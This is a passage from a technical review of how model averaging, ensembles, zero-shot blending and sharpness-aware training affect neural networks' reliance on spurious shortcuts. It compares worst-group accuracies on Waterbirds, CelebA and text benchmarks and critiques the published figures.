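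They also used Fisher information, which estimates how strongly a small change in a weight alters a model's predictions, to examine which weights each ability depends on. Their overlap score is 1 when two models depend on the same weights in the same proportions and 0 when they depend on separate ones. In two pairs of models, the score was 0.77 and 0.81 for the sentiment task, and 0.68 and 0.69 for the models' different shortcuts. This fits the idea that averaging preserves what the models store in the same weights, but the difference is modest and the measurement used only 200 reviews.

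*Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) applies the same approach to image models, planting visual cues to track what merging preserves. Other merging methods may preserve more of what each model learned, including shortcuts. Some of them discard small or conflicting parameter changes before averaging. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) finds that these methods work better than simple averaging when the language models being merged were trained for too long, but it does not examine shortcuts.

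### Models with different social biases

A second experiment used tweets and a less artificial correlation. In one training set, men wrote 80% of the tweets labeled positive and 20% of those labeled negative, while authors' ages were balanced. In the other, the same percentages applied to young authors, and gender was balanced. Zaman and colleagues trained a BERT model on each set and averaged the two models.

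They measured bias by comparing how often a model predicts each label for two groups of authors, $g$ and $\bar g$:

$$\text{gap}=\sum_y\big|P(\hat y=y\mid g)-P(\hat y=y\mid\bar g)\big|.$$

With two labels, a gap of 0.185 means the model predicts "positive" about 9 percentage points more often for one group than the other.

| | Biased model | Average of the two models | One model trained on both sets |
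|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between age groups | 0.185 | 0.063 | 0.099 |
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 87.1% | 89.4% |
| Gap between genders | 0.122 | 0.047 | 0.033 |
| Accuracy | 87.2% | 86.7% | 89.4% |

Averaging reduced both gaps by more than 60% and lowered accuracy by about half a point. However, the two reductions came from different averages, with the age-biased model weighted at 30% for the age gap and 40% for the gender gap. Zaman and colleagues chose these weights based on the measured gaps, so the choice required demographic information about the authors.

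A single model trained on both sets was more accurate and had a smaller gender gap. Pooling the sets weakens the correlations in the data. If the two sets are the same size, men write 65% of the positive tweets in the pooled data instead of 80%. Pooling the altered film reviews weakens a rule in this way only if another rule contradicts it, which may be why the model trained on all the reviews forgot only a few rules.

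Averaging is therefore most useful when different datasets contain different shortcuts and pooling the data would leave those shortcuts intact. X-ray classifiers trained at separate hospitals might be an example if each relied on its own hospital's metal tokens.

### How many weak shortcuts can dilute one another

Networks trained on the same data may still learn different cues if the data contains many. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) explains how averaging could then help even if every network relies on shortcuts.

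Their example has three classes: dogs, cows and camels. In training, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One network uses the animal's shape and the background, and another uses its shape and fur. The test image is a brown dog on grass. The first network gives scores of 0.4 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel. The second gives 0.4 for dog, 0 for cow and 0.6 for camel. Both networks are wrong, but their average scores are 0.4 for dog and 0.3 for each of the other classes, so averaging gives the right answer.

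Averaging the outputs of two networks that both misclassify an image can give the correct class only if there are at least three classes. With two classes, if both networks score the wrong class higher, the average of their outputs does too. Waterbirds and CelebA have only two classes, so an ensemble can classify an image correctly only if at least one member does.

In the general theory, each feature indicates a class. Core features always indicate the correct class. Spurious features do so in training, but at test time each one takes its value from a random class with probability $p$. With three classes, a spurious feature therefore indicates any particular wrong class with probability $p/3$.

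Suppose a network uses two core features and three spurious ones. It is wrong if all three spurious features vote for the same wrong class, which has probability $2(p/3)^3$. If two vote for one wrong class and the third votes for the other, the correct class ties with a wrong one at two votes each, and random noise decides. This has probability $6(p/3)^3$ and leads to an error half the time. The total is

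$$P(\text{error, one network})=2\Big(\frac p3\Big)^3+\frac12\cdot6\Big(\frac p3\Big)^3=\frac{5p^3}{27}.$$

Now combine it with a second network that uses two other core features and three other spurious ones. The correct class has four guaranteed votes, and a wrong class needs at least four of the six spurious votes even to tie. The same kind of count gives

$$P(\text{error, both combined})=\frac{2p^5}{81}+\frac{17p^6}{729}.$$

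For $p=0.9$, the error falls from 13.5% to 2.7%. Lin and colleagues found almost the same figures in simulations. (Their Proposition 1 gives the error of one network as $p^3/9$, which does not match those simulations, whereas $5p^3/27$ does.)

For larger numbers of features, they show that accuracy rises with

$$t=\frac{(1-p)\,n_s+n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}},$$

where $n_v$ and $n_s$ are the numbers of core and spurious features a network uses. Consider two networks that use equal numbers of features and have a fraction $\omega$ of their spurious features in common. Their Proposition 2 then implies that averaging the outputs changes $t$ to

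$$t_{\text{ensemble}}=t\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\omega}}.$$

With no overlap, $t$ rises by 41%, but with complete overlap it does not change. The theory therefore predicts that averaging will not help if one dominant shortcut leads every network to use the same spurious features.

The theory also suggests why averaging weights made Zaman and colleagues' models forget so thoroughly. It considers networks with two layers, one that selects features and one that uses them. Averaging the weights of two networks halves an unshared feature in both layers, which leaves it at a quarter of its strength, while a shared feature keeps its full strength. Averaging the outputs would leave the unshared feature at half strength. With six networks, the unshared feature keeps 1/36 of its strength when the weights are averaged and 1/6 when the outputs are. This extra weakening helps when the networks share core features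 and differ in their shortcuts, but hurts when they share a shortcut and differ in their core features.

Two assumptions limit what this means for minority groups: the spurious features change independently of one another, and accuracy is averaged over all the ways they can change. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that an ensemble may still fail in the worst case. If all six spurious features in the example indicate the same wrong class, they outweigh the four core features. A waterbird in a forest may be close to this case. Green colours, leaf textures and the absence of a horizon all suggest a landbird, so networks that relied on different parts of the background would all be misled.

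### One colour or 32

Lin and colleagues tested the theory on two versions of Colored MNIST with ten digits. In MultiColorMNIST, each digit comes with 32 coloured patches, and in training the colour of every patch indicates the label. In SingleColorMNIST, all the patches have the same colour, so there is only one shortcut. At test time, each shortcut takes a random colour with probability $p$. The researchers trained small two-layer networks from different initial weights and averaged their outputs. These are the test accuracies for $p=0.8$.

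| Networks in the ensemble | 32 shortcuts | One shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 62.0% | 27.8% |
| 8 | 63.5% | 27.7% |
| 16 | 64.9% | 27.8% |

When there was only one shortcut, averaging 16 networks did not help. A rule that uses only colour would be right on the 20% of images that keep their colour and on a tenth of the rest, or 28% in total. The networks' accuracy was almost exactly the same, so they seem to have ignored the digit.

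With 32 shortcuts, averaging raised accuracy by more than 15 points. Lin and colleagues blacked out one patch at a time to find which ones each network used. Separate networks relied on different subsets of the patches, and their ensemble used more of them, so accuracy could rise without any network learning more about the digit. A vote among all 32 patches that ignored the digit would be right about 90% of the time, so the ensemble of 16 was still far from fully using the shortcuts.

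### Blending a zero-shot classifier with a trained one

Another way to combine models that rely on different cues is to include one that never trained on the biased dataset. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with short descriptions such as "photo of a waterbird". This is called zero-shot classification. WiSE-FT blends a zero-shot CLIP model with a version fine-tuned for the task. On five variants of ImageNet, which include sketches and other unusual images, Lin and colleagues list average accuracies of 58.1% for zero-shot CLIP, 53.8% for the fine-tuned model and 63.0% for the blend.

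In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) tested WiSE-FT on Waterbirds and CelebA. They kept CLIP's features fixed, trained a linear layer on them with ERM, and blended the layer's outputs with the zero-shot predictions. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets, for two CLIP models, of which ViT-L/14 is the larger.

| Dataset | CLIP model | Zero-shot | Trained layer | Blend |
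|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 74.0% (81.9%) | 11.9% (94.7%) | 85.6% (88.6%) |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 62.1% (71.9%) | 28.3% (94.7%) | 80.0% (87.4%) |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 36.6% (92.2%) | 7.9% (93.5%) | 49.8% (91.0%) |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 25.7% (87.3%) | 65.9% (97.6%) | 65.9% (97.6%) |

In three of the four cases, the blend had higher worst-group accuracy than either classifier alone. On CelebA with ResNet-50, this seems to be because the two classifiers make opposite errors. The trained layer is right on nearly 95% of all faces but on only 12% of its worst group. Only the blond men are a small enough group for both figures to hold, so the trained layer must label most of them "not blond". The zero-shot classifier is wrong on 18% of all faces but on no more than 26% of any group. Blond people make up about 15% of the faces, so they can account for at most 4 of those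 18 percentage points. Most of its errors must therefore be on people with other hair colours, whom it labels "blond".

Blending cancels some of these opposite errors. Part of the improvement may come from a better threshold for predicting "blond", which would raise accuracy on blond men even if the classifier relied on gender as much as before. Worst-group accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

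The two classifiers also have different weaknesses on Waterbirds with ResNet-50. A blend of two classifiers can be right only where at least one of them is. On the trained layer's worst group, that layer is right 7.9% of the time and the blend at least 49.8%, so the zero-shot classifier must be right at least 41.9% of the time. The zero-shot classifier's worst-group accuracy is 36.6%, so its worst group must be a different one. The blend still misclassified half of its own worst group. Zhang and Ré trained a small network on the same features, using a loss that pulls together dissimilar images of the same class, and it reached 83.7% on its worst group. The features therefore contained information about the birds that blending did not use.

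With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, the blend had the same worst-group and average accuracy as the trained layer. The zero-shot classifier's worst-group accuracy was much lower, so tuning may have given it little or no weight.

Zhang and Ré needed no group labels for training, but they used group labels in the validation data for this tuning. On CelebA, someone who chose the mixture by average accuracy would have had good reason to prefer the trained layer, which scored 94.7% on average but failed on most blond men. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) proposes a way to combine models that takes distribution shift into account. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, the ensemble's worst-group accuracy was 2.0 points higher than that of a method based on distributionally robust optimization.

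### Networks trained to disagree

If networks do not differ on their own, an extra loss term can make them differ. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* tests this on three datasets in which several cues predict the training labels equally well. ColorDSprites contains simple shapes that vary in colour, orientation, size and form, and UTKFace and a subset of CelebA contain faces.

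The researchers trained 100 ResNet-18 networks on each dataset. Without the extra term, all 100 followed the same cue, which was colour in ColorDSprites, ethnicity in UTKFace and pale skin in CelebA. The diversified networks minimized

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\text{div}},$$

where the first term is the usual classification loss and the second falls as the networks' predictions move apart. The weight $\gamma$ sets the balance between them.

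The networks must disagree on images where the cues conflict, because every cue predicts the same label on the training images. The researchers used either real images of this kind or 3,000 synthetic ones from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They trained the diffusion model on the same biased data but stopped at an intermediate stage, when it produced combinations of cues absent from that data. With longer training, it reproduced the correlations in the data.

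The researchers tried five versions of the disagreement term. For each case, the table shows the version that moved the most networks away from the shortcut. The last two columns give average accuracy on held-out images in which the cues still agree.

| Dataset | Still follow the shortcut (real images) | Still follow the shortcut (synthetic images) | Accuracy without disagreement | Accuracy (synthetic images) |
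|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites | 84% | 89% | 100% | 79% |
| UTKFace | 62% | 77% | 92% | 82% |
| CelebA | 86% | 91% | 86% | 65% |

Even in the most favourable case, most of the networks still relied on the original cue, so an equal vote would tend to match their predictions. Accuracy on the other cues rose by 0.5 to 8.2 points after diversification, depending on the dataset and the disagreement term, but accuracy on ordinary images often fell by more.

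A diverse set of networks may be more useful as a source of candidates than as an ensemble. Teney and colleagues, who made the four-picture collages, also trained diverse networks and then selected the best one. As with Colored MNIST, though, selecting the best one requires either images on which the shortcut fails or someone who knows which cue the network should use.

### Diverse classifiers on the same features

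To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, report much larger improvements from a method that combines diversity with last-layer retraining. Instead of refitting the final linear layer on the frozen features, they replace it with a set of prototypes. A prototype is a point in feature space that represents a class, and an image is more likely to belong to a class if its features lie closer to that class's prototype. With $h(x)$ for the features of image $x$, $p_k$ for the prototype of class $k$ and $D$ for a scaled distance, one classifier computes

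$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-D(h(x),\,p_y)}}{\sum_k e^{-D(h(x),\,p_k)}}.$$

The method trains 15 such classifiers one after another and averages their probabilities. Each one trains on a different random subset of the validation data, balanced by class or, if group labels are available, by group. A penalty pushes its prototypes to point in different directions from those of earlier classifiers. The table gives worst-group accuracy and includes results for CivilComments and MultiNLI. MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are a shortcut for "contradiction".

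| Dataset | ERM | 15 classifiers, balanced by class | 15 classifiers, balanced by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 77.9% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| CelebA | 66.5% | 84.6% | 90.3% |
| MultiNLI | 66.5% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| CivilComments | 69.4% | 68.9% | 70.8% |

Combining classifiers accounts for only a minor part of this improvement. To and colleagues varied the number of prototypes per class on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other datasets. Going from one to 15 raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 3.7% in relative terms, or about three points for a classifier that starts at 90%. Using more than 15 gave no further improvement. By comparison, the full method is 16 points above ERM on Waterbirds.

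Refitting on better-balanced data probably explains much of the rest. The Waterbirds validation set has the same even split of backgrounds as the test set, so balancing it by class also balances it by group. That would explain why group labels made no difference on Waterbirds. The CelebA validation set lacks this balance, and group labels added almost six points there. In the same comparison, ordinary last-layer retraining, which also uses group-balanced data, reached 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, only one or two points below the ensemble.

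The tuning also used group information, because To and colleagues chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on part of the validation data. Computing that accuracy for the usual four groups requires group labels.

Diversity does seem to account for the smaller gain from adding classifiers. When every classifier trained on the same subset, accuracy soon stopped rising as more were added. Using different random subsets helped, and the similarity penalty helped further. An ensemble of ordinary linear layers, trained on random group-balanced subsets, did about as well as standard last-layer retraining. The diverse prototypes most clearly outperformed other ensembles on Living17, a dataset of animal classes whose test images show subtypes absent from training. Their worst-group accuracy there was 63.0%, compared with 47.0% for the best of three conventional ensembles on the same features. On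 Waterbirds, where all the ensembles trained on group-balanced data, the figures were 94.1% and 93.7%.

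## Scores on Waterbirds, CelebA and text benchmarks

Several sharpness-aware training methods have published worst-group scores on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. Same-recipe ensembles have a few such scores, and weight averages have almost none.

### Sharpness-aware training without group labels

*Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* compares ASAM, the variant of SAM that scales its perturbation to the weights, with ERM and group DRO. ASAM's scores differ between an earlier version of the paper and the one published in 2025, so the table of worst-group accuracies gives both.

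| Dataset | ERM | ASAM (earlier version) | ASAM (published version) | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 72.4% | 72.4% | 90.6% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 43.3% | 46.5% | 87.2% |
| CivilComments | 56.0% | 61.6% | 58.9% | 70.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.6% | not reported | 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, ASAM closed about a third of the gap between ERM and group DRO. On CelebA it did slightly worse than ERM in both versions, and on MultiNLI it gained less than a point.

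The researchers trained the ASAM networks themselves but copied the ERM and group DRO figures from earlier papers. They tried four perturbation sizes and several learning rates, batch sizes and weight penalties for ASAM, then kept the network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Some of ASAM's advantage on Waterbirds may therefore come from tuning.

The text results look weaker still next to a carefully tuned baseline. Idrissi and colleagues reached 61.3% on CivilComments and 67.6% on MultiNLI with ERM, about the same as ASAM. Sampling the classes equally often, which needs no group labels during training, raised their CivilComments score to 67.5%.

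The shortcut applies less often in MultiNLI than in the image datasets. Only 7% of MultiNLI's training pairs contain one of the listed negation words, so a model has to learn other cues for the remaining 93%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest this is why simple balancing helped little there (69.6% at best), while group DRO reached 78.0%. Balancing removes the correlation but also discards or down-weights much useful data.

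Ji, Moon and colleagues (2025) report a second set of scores in *Achieving Distributional Robustness with Group-Wise Flat Minima*. They trained ERM and three sharpness-aware methods in the same setup, which avoids the problem of copied baselines. One of these methods, GSAM, adds a term to SAM that shrinks the gap between the losses at the perturbed and original points. The table gives worst-group accuracy with its standard deviation over three runs.

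| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.1% ± 2.4 | 46.5% ± 3.1 |
| SAM | 78.5% ± 1.0 | 50.2% ± 5.8 |
| ASAM | 63.2% ± 1.1 | 48.8% ± 5.6 |
| GSAM | 75.4% ± 1.4 | 45.0% ± 7.3 |

SAM gained 1.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.7 on CelebA, both less than one standard error of the difference (1.5 and 3.8 points). GSAM's losses are also close to the noise level. The only clear effect is ASAM's loss of 14 points on Waterbirds, whereas it gained 9 there in the other comparison.

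Perturbation size may explain part of this disagreement. Ji and colleagues used 0.05 for every method, whereas the ASAM networks in the other comparison used values selected by a search between 0.05 and 0.8. ASAM multiplies its step by the size of the weights, so the same setting can produce very different steps in ASAM and SAM.

ASAM's low score evidently also reflects a shift toward predicting "landbird". Average accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 89.2% with ERM to 93.6% with ASAM, while worst-group accuracy fell. If these averages count every test image equally, as their low values suggest, the group sizes imply that ERM misclassified at least 7% of all landbirds and ASAM at most 3%. ASAM's worst group must then consist of waterbirds, because an error rate of 37% on either group of landbirds would put the average below 86%. A change in the decision threshold could produce this shift without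 any change in how much the networks relied on the background.

The article's results also conflict with each other. Ji and colleagues list an "equal opportunity" gap of 0.41 for SAM on Waterbirds. This gap is usually defined as the difference in accuracy between two groups of the same class, so one of those groups can be at most 59% accurate, which is incompatible with a worst-group accuracy of 78.5%. ERM's gap of 0.31 has the same problem, since it implies a group with at most 69% accuracy. The two tables may describe different networks, but either way, the small differences between methods deserve little weight.

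Sharpness-aware training did somewhat better on UTKFace, where the task is to classify gender and the groups combine gender with eight age bands. Worst-group accuracy was 75.5% for ERM, 76.2% for SAM, 76.7% for ASAM and 78.0% for GSAM. GSAM's gain of 2.5 points over ERM is well outside the variation between runs. Age is probably a weaker cue to gender than background is to bird type in Waterbirds, so the gain may come from better generalization overall, which also helps the worst group.

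### Adding group labels to sharpness-aware training

If ordinary SAM fails because it perturbs the average loss, a natural response is to combine it with group labels. ASGDRO and G2-SAM (proposed by Ji and colleagues) do this in different ways.

ASGDRO uses ASAM's perturbation of the average loss $L$, which moves the parameters $\theta$ to $\theta+\epsilon$ with

$$\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{T^2\nabla L(\theta)}{\|T\nabla L(\theta)\|},$$

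where $\rho$ is the perturbation size and $T$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the sizes of the weights. It then measures the loss $L_g$ of every group at this one shared point and adjusts a weight $q_g$ for each group:

$$q_g\ \leftarrow\ \frac{q_g\,e^{\gamma L_g(\theta+\epsilon)}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\gamma L_h(\theta+\epsilon)}},\qquad \theta\ \leftarrow\ \theta-\eta\sum_g q_g\nabla L_g(\theta+\epsilon).$$

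The researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.01, so a group whose loss is 1 higher than another's gains about 1% in relative weight per step, or a factor of 2.7 over 100 steps. The method is group DRO, except that it computes both the group losses and the final gradient at the perturbed point.

G2-SAM gives each selected group its own perturbation. At every step it finds the quarter of the groups with the highest loss, perturbs the parameters in the direction that most increases each such group's loss, and records how much the loss rises. Its objective averages

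$$L_g(\theta)+\lambda\big[L_g(\theta+\epsilon_g)-L_g(\theta)\big],\qquad \epsilon_g=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L_g(\theta)}{\|\nabla L_g(\theta)\|},$$

over the selected groups. Waterbirds and CelebA have four groups each, so a quarter means only the worst one. Ji and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, which makes the objective 90% the ordinary loss of the worst group and 10% its loss after perturbation. Over a short distance the bracket is about $\rho\|\nabla L_g\|$, so with $\rho=0.05$ the flatness penalty is only 0.005 times the length of the gradient. On these two datasets, G2-SAM is close to plain worst-group training.

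Comparing ASGDRO with group DRO gives a rough estimate of what flatness adds once a method has group labels.

| Dataset | Group DRO | ASGDRO (earlier version) | ASGDRO (published version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.6% | 91.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 87.2% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| CivilComments | 70.0% | 71.4% | 71.8% |
| MultiNLI | 77.7% | 79.0% | not reported |

On Waterbirds, group DRO scores 27 points higher than ERM, and ASGDRO adds less than 1 point to that. On CelebA, group DRO scores 39 points higher than ERM, and ASGDRO adds at most 4. Nearly all of the improvement over ERM in this comparison comes from using group labels.

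Even these small gains are uncertain, because the group DRO scores are copied. Group DRO scores listed by To and colleagues are 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 2.3 points. By those figures, ASGDRO has no advantage on Waterbirds and leads by 2 points on CelebA. ASGDRO also has two tuned settings that ordinary ERM lacks, the perturbation size and a correction for group size.

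Two experiments with planted shortcuts separate the factors better, because in each one a single team trained all four kinds of network. In the H-CMNIST dataset, from *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, a digit's colour and shape both define the label. The shortcut is the position of a white box, which matches the label in 95% of the training images. At test time the researchers reversed the box positions and removed the colour, leaving shape as the only reliable cue. In the second experiment, by Ji and colleagues, the shortcut is the digit's colour, red or green, which matches the label in 99% of the training images. The table gives average accuracy for the box experiment and worst-group accuracy for the colour experiment.

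| Shortcut | ERM | Flatness only | Group labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box position | 34.6% | 34.8% | 57.5% | 66.6% |
| Digit colour | 41.8% | 38.0% | 78.4% | 86.4% |

For the box, "flatness only" means ASAM and "both" means ASGDRO. For the colour, they mean SAM and G2-SAM. In each experiment, flatness without group labels did not help, while adding flatness to group labels raised accuracy by 8 or 9 points. This fits the earlier argument that flatness of the average loss does little to protect a minority. The box result is noisy, however, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points for ASGDRO.

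The colour result differs from that of Barsbey and colleagues, who found that ASAM substantially improved accuracy on Colored MNIST. They varied the perturbation size widely and reported the best result, whereas Ji and colleagues kept it at 0.05. With weaker correlations of 90% and 95%, SAM again did about as well as ERM, and all four methods had worst-group accuracies of at least 86%.

G2-SAM's scores on Waterbirds and CelebA are harder to interpret because Ji and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer after the main training. Their tables give 91.9% on Waterbirds and 89.7% on CelebA, but their text gives 92.9% and 90.2%. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, they also applied it to the other methods on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was then 89.5% for ERM, 89.9% for group DRO and 92.8% for SAM. Going by the table, ordinary SAM with a fine-tuned last layer slightly outperformed G2-SAM, which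 uses group-specific perturbations.

This is the most favourable Waterbirds result for SAM. It suggests that SAM may learn somewhat better features, which its original final layer does not use well. But last-layer retraining on ordinary ERM features reached 92.9% in the figures To and colleagues list, so a better ERM recipe may help as much as SAM here.

In an ablation on FairFace, a set of faces balanced by race, removing the sharpness term from G2-SAM lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.6% to 90.6%. ERM scored 93.0% on the same task. Concentrating on the worst group without the sharpness term was therefore worse than ordinary training, and most of the sharpness term's 3-point gain made up for that loss.

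In DomainBed, the test images look unlike the training images, and the group labels are domain labels. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* lists average accuracies of 63.3% for ERM, 60.7% for group DRO, 65.1% for GSAM and 65.9% for ASGDRO. Compared with ERM, using domain labels alone (group DRO) lowered accuracy and seeking flatness alone (GSAM) raised it, the opposite of the pattern on CelebA.

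### Ensembles trained with the same recipe

*Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation* (Kenfack, Aïvodji and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2024) provides the most direct test of ordinary ensembles. Its ensembles take a majority vote among networks that differ only in their random seed. The table gives worst-group accuracy and includes single networks of two sizes.

| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
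| One ResNet-18 | 54.1% | 32.3% |
| One ResNet-50 | 65.6% | 37.5% |
| Ensemble | 59.3% | 37.2% |
| One ResNet-18 with last-layer retraining | 86.7% | 88.9% |

The paper is ambiguous about the size of the networks in the ensemble, so it is unclear whether the ensemble helped. The text describes an ensemble of the smaller networks, in which case voting gained about 5 points on each dataset. But a second table, for ResNet-50 networks, repeats the same Waterbirds figure. If the members were ResNet-50 networks, voting lost 6 points on Waterbirds and changed almost nothing on CelebA.

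The ensemble seems more likely to have consisted of ResNet-18s than ResNet-50s. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.4%, above the 83.8% of one ResNet-18 but below the 85.7% of one ResNet-50, and ensembles seldom have lower average accuracy than their members. The same holds for the networks with retrained last layers. A 5-point gain is real progress for a method that ignores groups, but it is small compared with the 33 points on Waterbirds and 57 on CelebA that last-layer retraining added to a single ResNet-18.

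The CelebA figures also show that the networks mostly recognise the same blond men and fail on the same ones. If 11 networks each had an independent 32.3% chance of being right about any given blond man, their majority vote would be right only 11% of the time, but the ensemble was right 37% of the time. The gain over a single network is small in absolute terms. Of the 180 blond men in the usual test set, the ensemble recognised about 67 and the single ResNet-18 about 58.

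Voting did make the results more consistent. On Waterbirds, the standard deviation between runs fell from 2.2 points for one ResNet-18 to 0.4 for the ensemble, as the bias-variance decomposition predicts. Kenfack and colleagues drew the networks for their distillation experiments from a common pool. If they did the same for the voting ensembles, some ensembles would share members, and the 0.4 would understate the true variation.

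On CivilComments, the ensemble scored 76.1%, compared with 75.9% for one BERT model and 75.5% for the smaller DistilBERT. These scores are much higher than those in the ASAM comparison, partly because the groups differ. Kenfack and colleagues merged all mentions of gender, race and sexual orientation into one attribute. The ASAM comparison used the lowest accuracy over 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels.

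Their paper is mainly about knowledge distillation, in which a single "student" network learns to reproduce the averaged outputs of several "teachers". Using one student avoids the extra computation of running an ensemble, but distillation also removed any benefit to the worst group. A ResNet-18 student of ten ordinary teachers scored 46.4% on Waterbirds and 28.8% on CelebA, lower than the same network trained directly on the labels. With a ResNet-50 student, the gap shrank to about 2 points.

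To improve on this, Kenfack and colleagues compare each teacher $t$ with a network $b$ known to rely on the shortcut. For every image they weight the teacher by

$$w_t=1-\cos\big(\nabla\ell_t,\nabla\ell_b\big),$$

where $\nabla\ell_t$ and $\nabla\ell_b$ are the gradients that would move the student toward the teacher and toward the biased network. Teachers that pull the student in the same direction as the biased network get little weight. With five teachers, of which only one had a retrained last layer, this weighting clearly improved the worst group, while simpler methods relied more on the biased majority. When all the teachers were biased, the weighting helped much less, as there was no better teacher to favour.

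### The missing scores for weight averaging

Few, if any, comparable measurements of weight averaging exist. The papers that introduced stochastic weight averaging, SWAD and DiWA do not report worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds or CelebA. In its published version, *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* still describes the robustness of weight averaging under strong spurious correlations as something researchers need to verify. It cites the DiWA paper as evidence against that robustness, and the relevant experiment in that paper uses Colored MNIST.

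The evidence against weight averaging on these benchmarks therefore comes mostly from theory and from experiments with planted shortcuts. The ensemble scores add some indirect support, because weight averages and ensembles make similar predictions when the networks' weights are close together. A weight average would therefore probably gain at most a few points on the worst group. Averaging copies from one run should help less than ensembling separate runs, since the copies make more similar errors.

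Filling this gap would take little computation. One could save copies of the weights during an ordinary Waterbirds run, average them, and compare the averaged network's accuracy on each of the four groups with the final network's.

### Why small differences mean little

An accuracy of $p$ measured on $n$ test images has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For CelebA's 180 blond men, this is 2.2 percentage points when accuracy is 90% and 3.7 points when it is near 50%. For the 642 waterbirds on land, it is about half as large. Methods tested on the same images share part of this error, but readers usually want to know whether a method would also do better on new images. ASGDRO's lead of 3.8 points over group DRO on CelebA amounts to about seven images.

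The training recipe makes an even larger difference. The table lists worst-group accuracies for ERM from several papers, all for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Reported by | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (copied) | 63.7% | 47.8% |
| Kenfack and colleagues | 65.6% | 37.5% |
| To and colleagues, standard recipe | 69.1% | 57.6% |
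| Ji and colleagues | 77.1% | 46.5% |
| To and colleagues, stronger recipe | 77.9% | 66.5% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 79.7% |

The highest baseline exceeds the lowest by 25 points on Waterbirds and by 42 on CelebA. No sharpness-aware method without group labels gains nearly that much. The stronger recipe of To and colleagues, with longer training and more image augmentation, raised ERM's score on Waterbirds by 8.8 points, about as much as ASAM's 8.7-point advantage over its copied baseline. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the same recipe raised ERM's score from 41.7% to 75.6%.

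Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for ERM on Waterbirds, and the best scored 6.2 points higher in worst-group accuracy than the fifth best. For group DRO, the corresponding gap was 1.8 points. A method can therefore easily appear several points better than the baseline because a researcher tuned it more thoroughly.

The strength of the correlation in the dataset has an even larger effect. In *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Waterbirds and CelebA with six levels of correlation between the shortcut and the label, and trained an ERM network on each version. These are the worst-group accuracies.

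| Training correlation | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.4% | 62.2% |
| 80% | 83.4% | 62.2% |
| 90% | 76.4% | 61.1% |
| 95% | 71.3% | 57.2% |
| 99% | 48.7% | 45.6% |
| 100% | 30.3% | 40.0% |

On Waterbirds, accuracy falls by 13 points between 70% and 95%, and by another 41 points between 95% and 100%. The network does not switch suddenly from the bird to the background. It relies on the background more and more as exceptions become rare, and the last few exceptions matter most. Refitting the final layer with group labels reduced the total decline from 54 points to 8, so most of the information about the bird was still present in the features. (At the two highest levels, the researchers kept 5% of exceptions in the data for refitting.)

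On CelebA, by contrast, weakening the correlation from 95% to 70% raised worst-group accuracy by only 5 points, to 62%. Much of the error at ordinary correlation levels must therefore have a cause other than the correlation, such as hair that is hard to classify or the wrong labels that Ghaznavi and colleagues noticed in the dataset. They trained with balanced classes, so the rarity of blond hair is a less likely explanation. A method could therefore improve its CelebA score considerably without reducing its reliance on gender.

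It is still common to compare scores from different sources. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes generating extra training images to counter shortcuts, compares its own ERM results from three runs with scores for other methods copied from their original papers. Copying scores saves a lot of computation, but it makes every difference in training recipe look like a difference between methods.

Tuning with group labels further complicates the comparisons. In *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe two main uses of a group-labelled dataset, choosing among trained models and training on the labelled examples directly. Methods advertised as needing no group labels often still use them to choose among models. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead of using group labels, ERM's worst-group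 accuracy fell by 15.6 points, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. Group DRO's fell by 14.9 points, even though it was trained with group labels.

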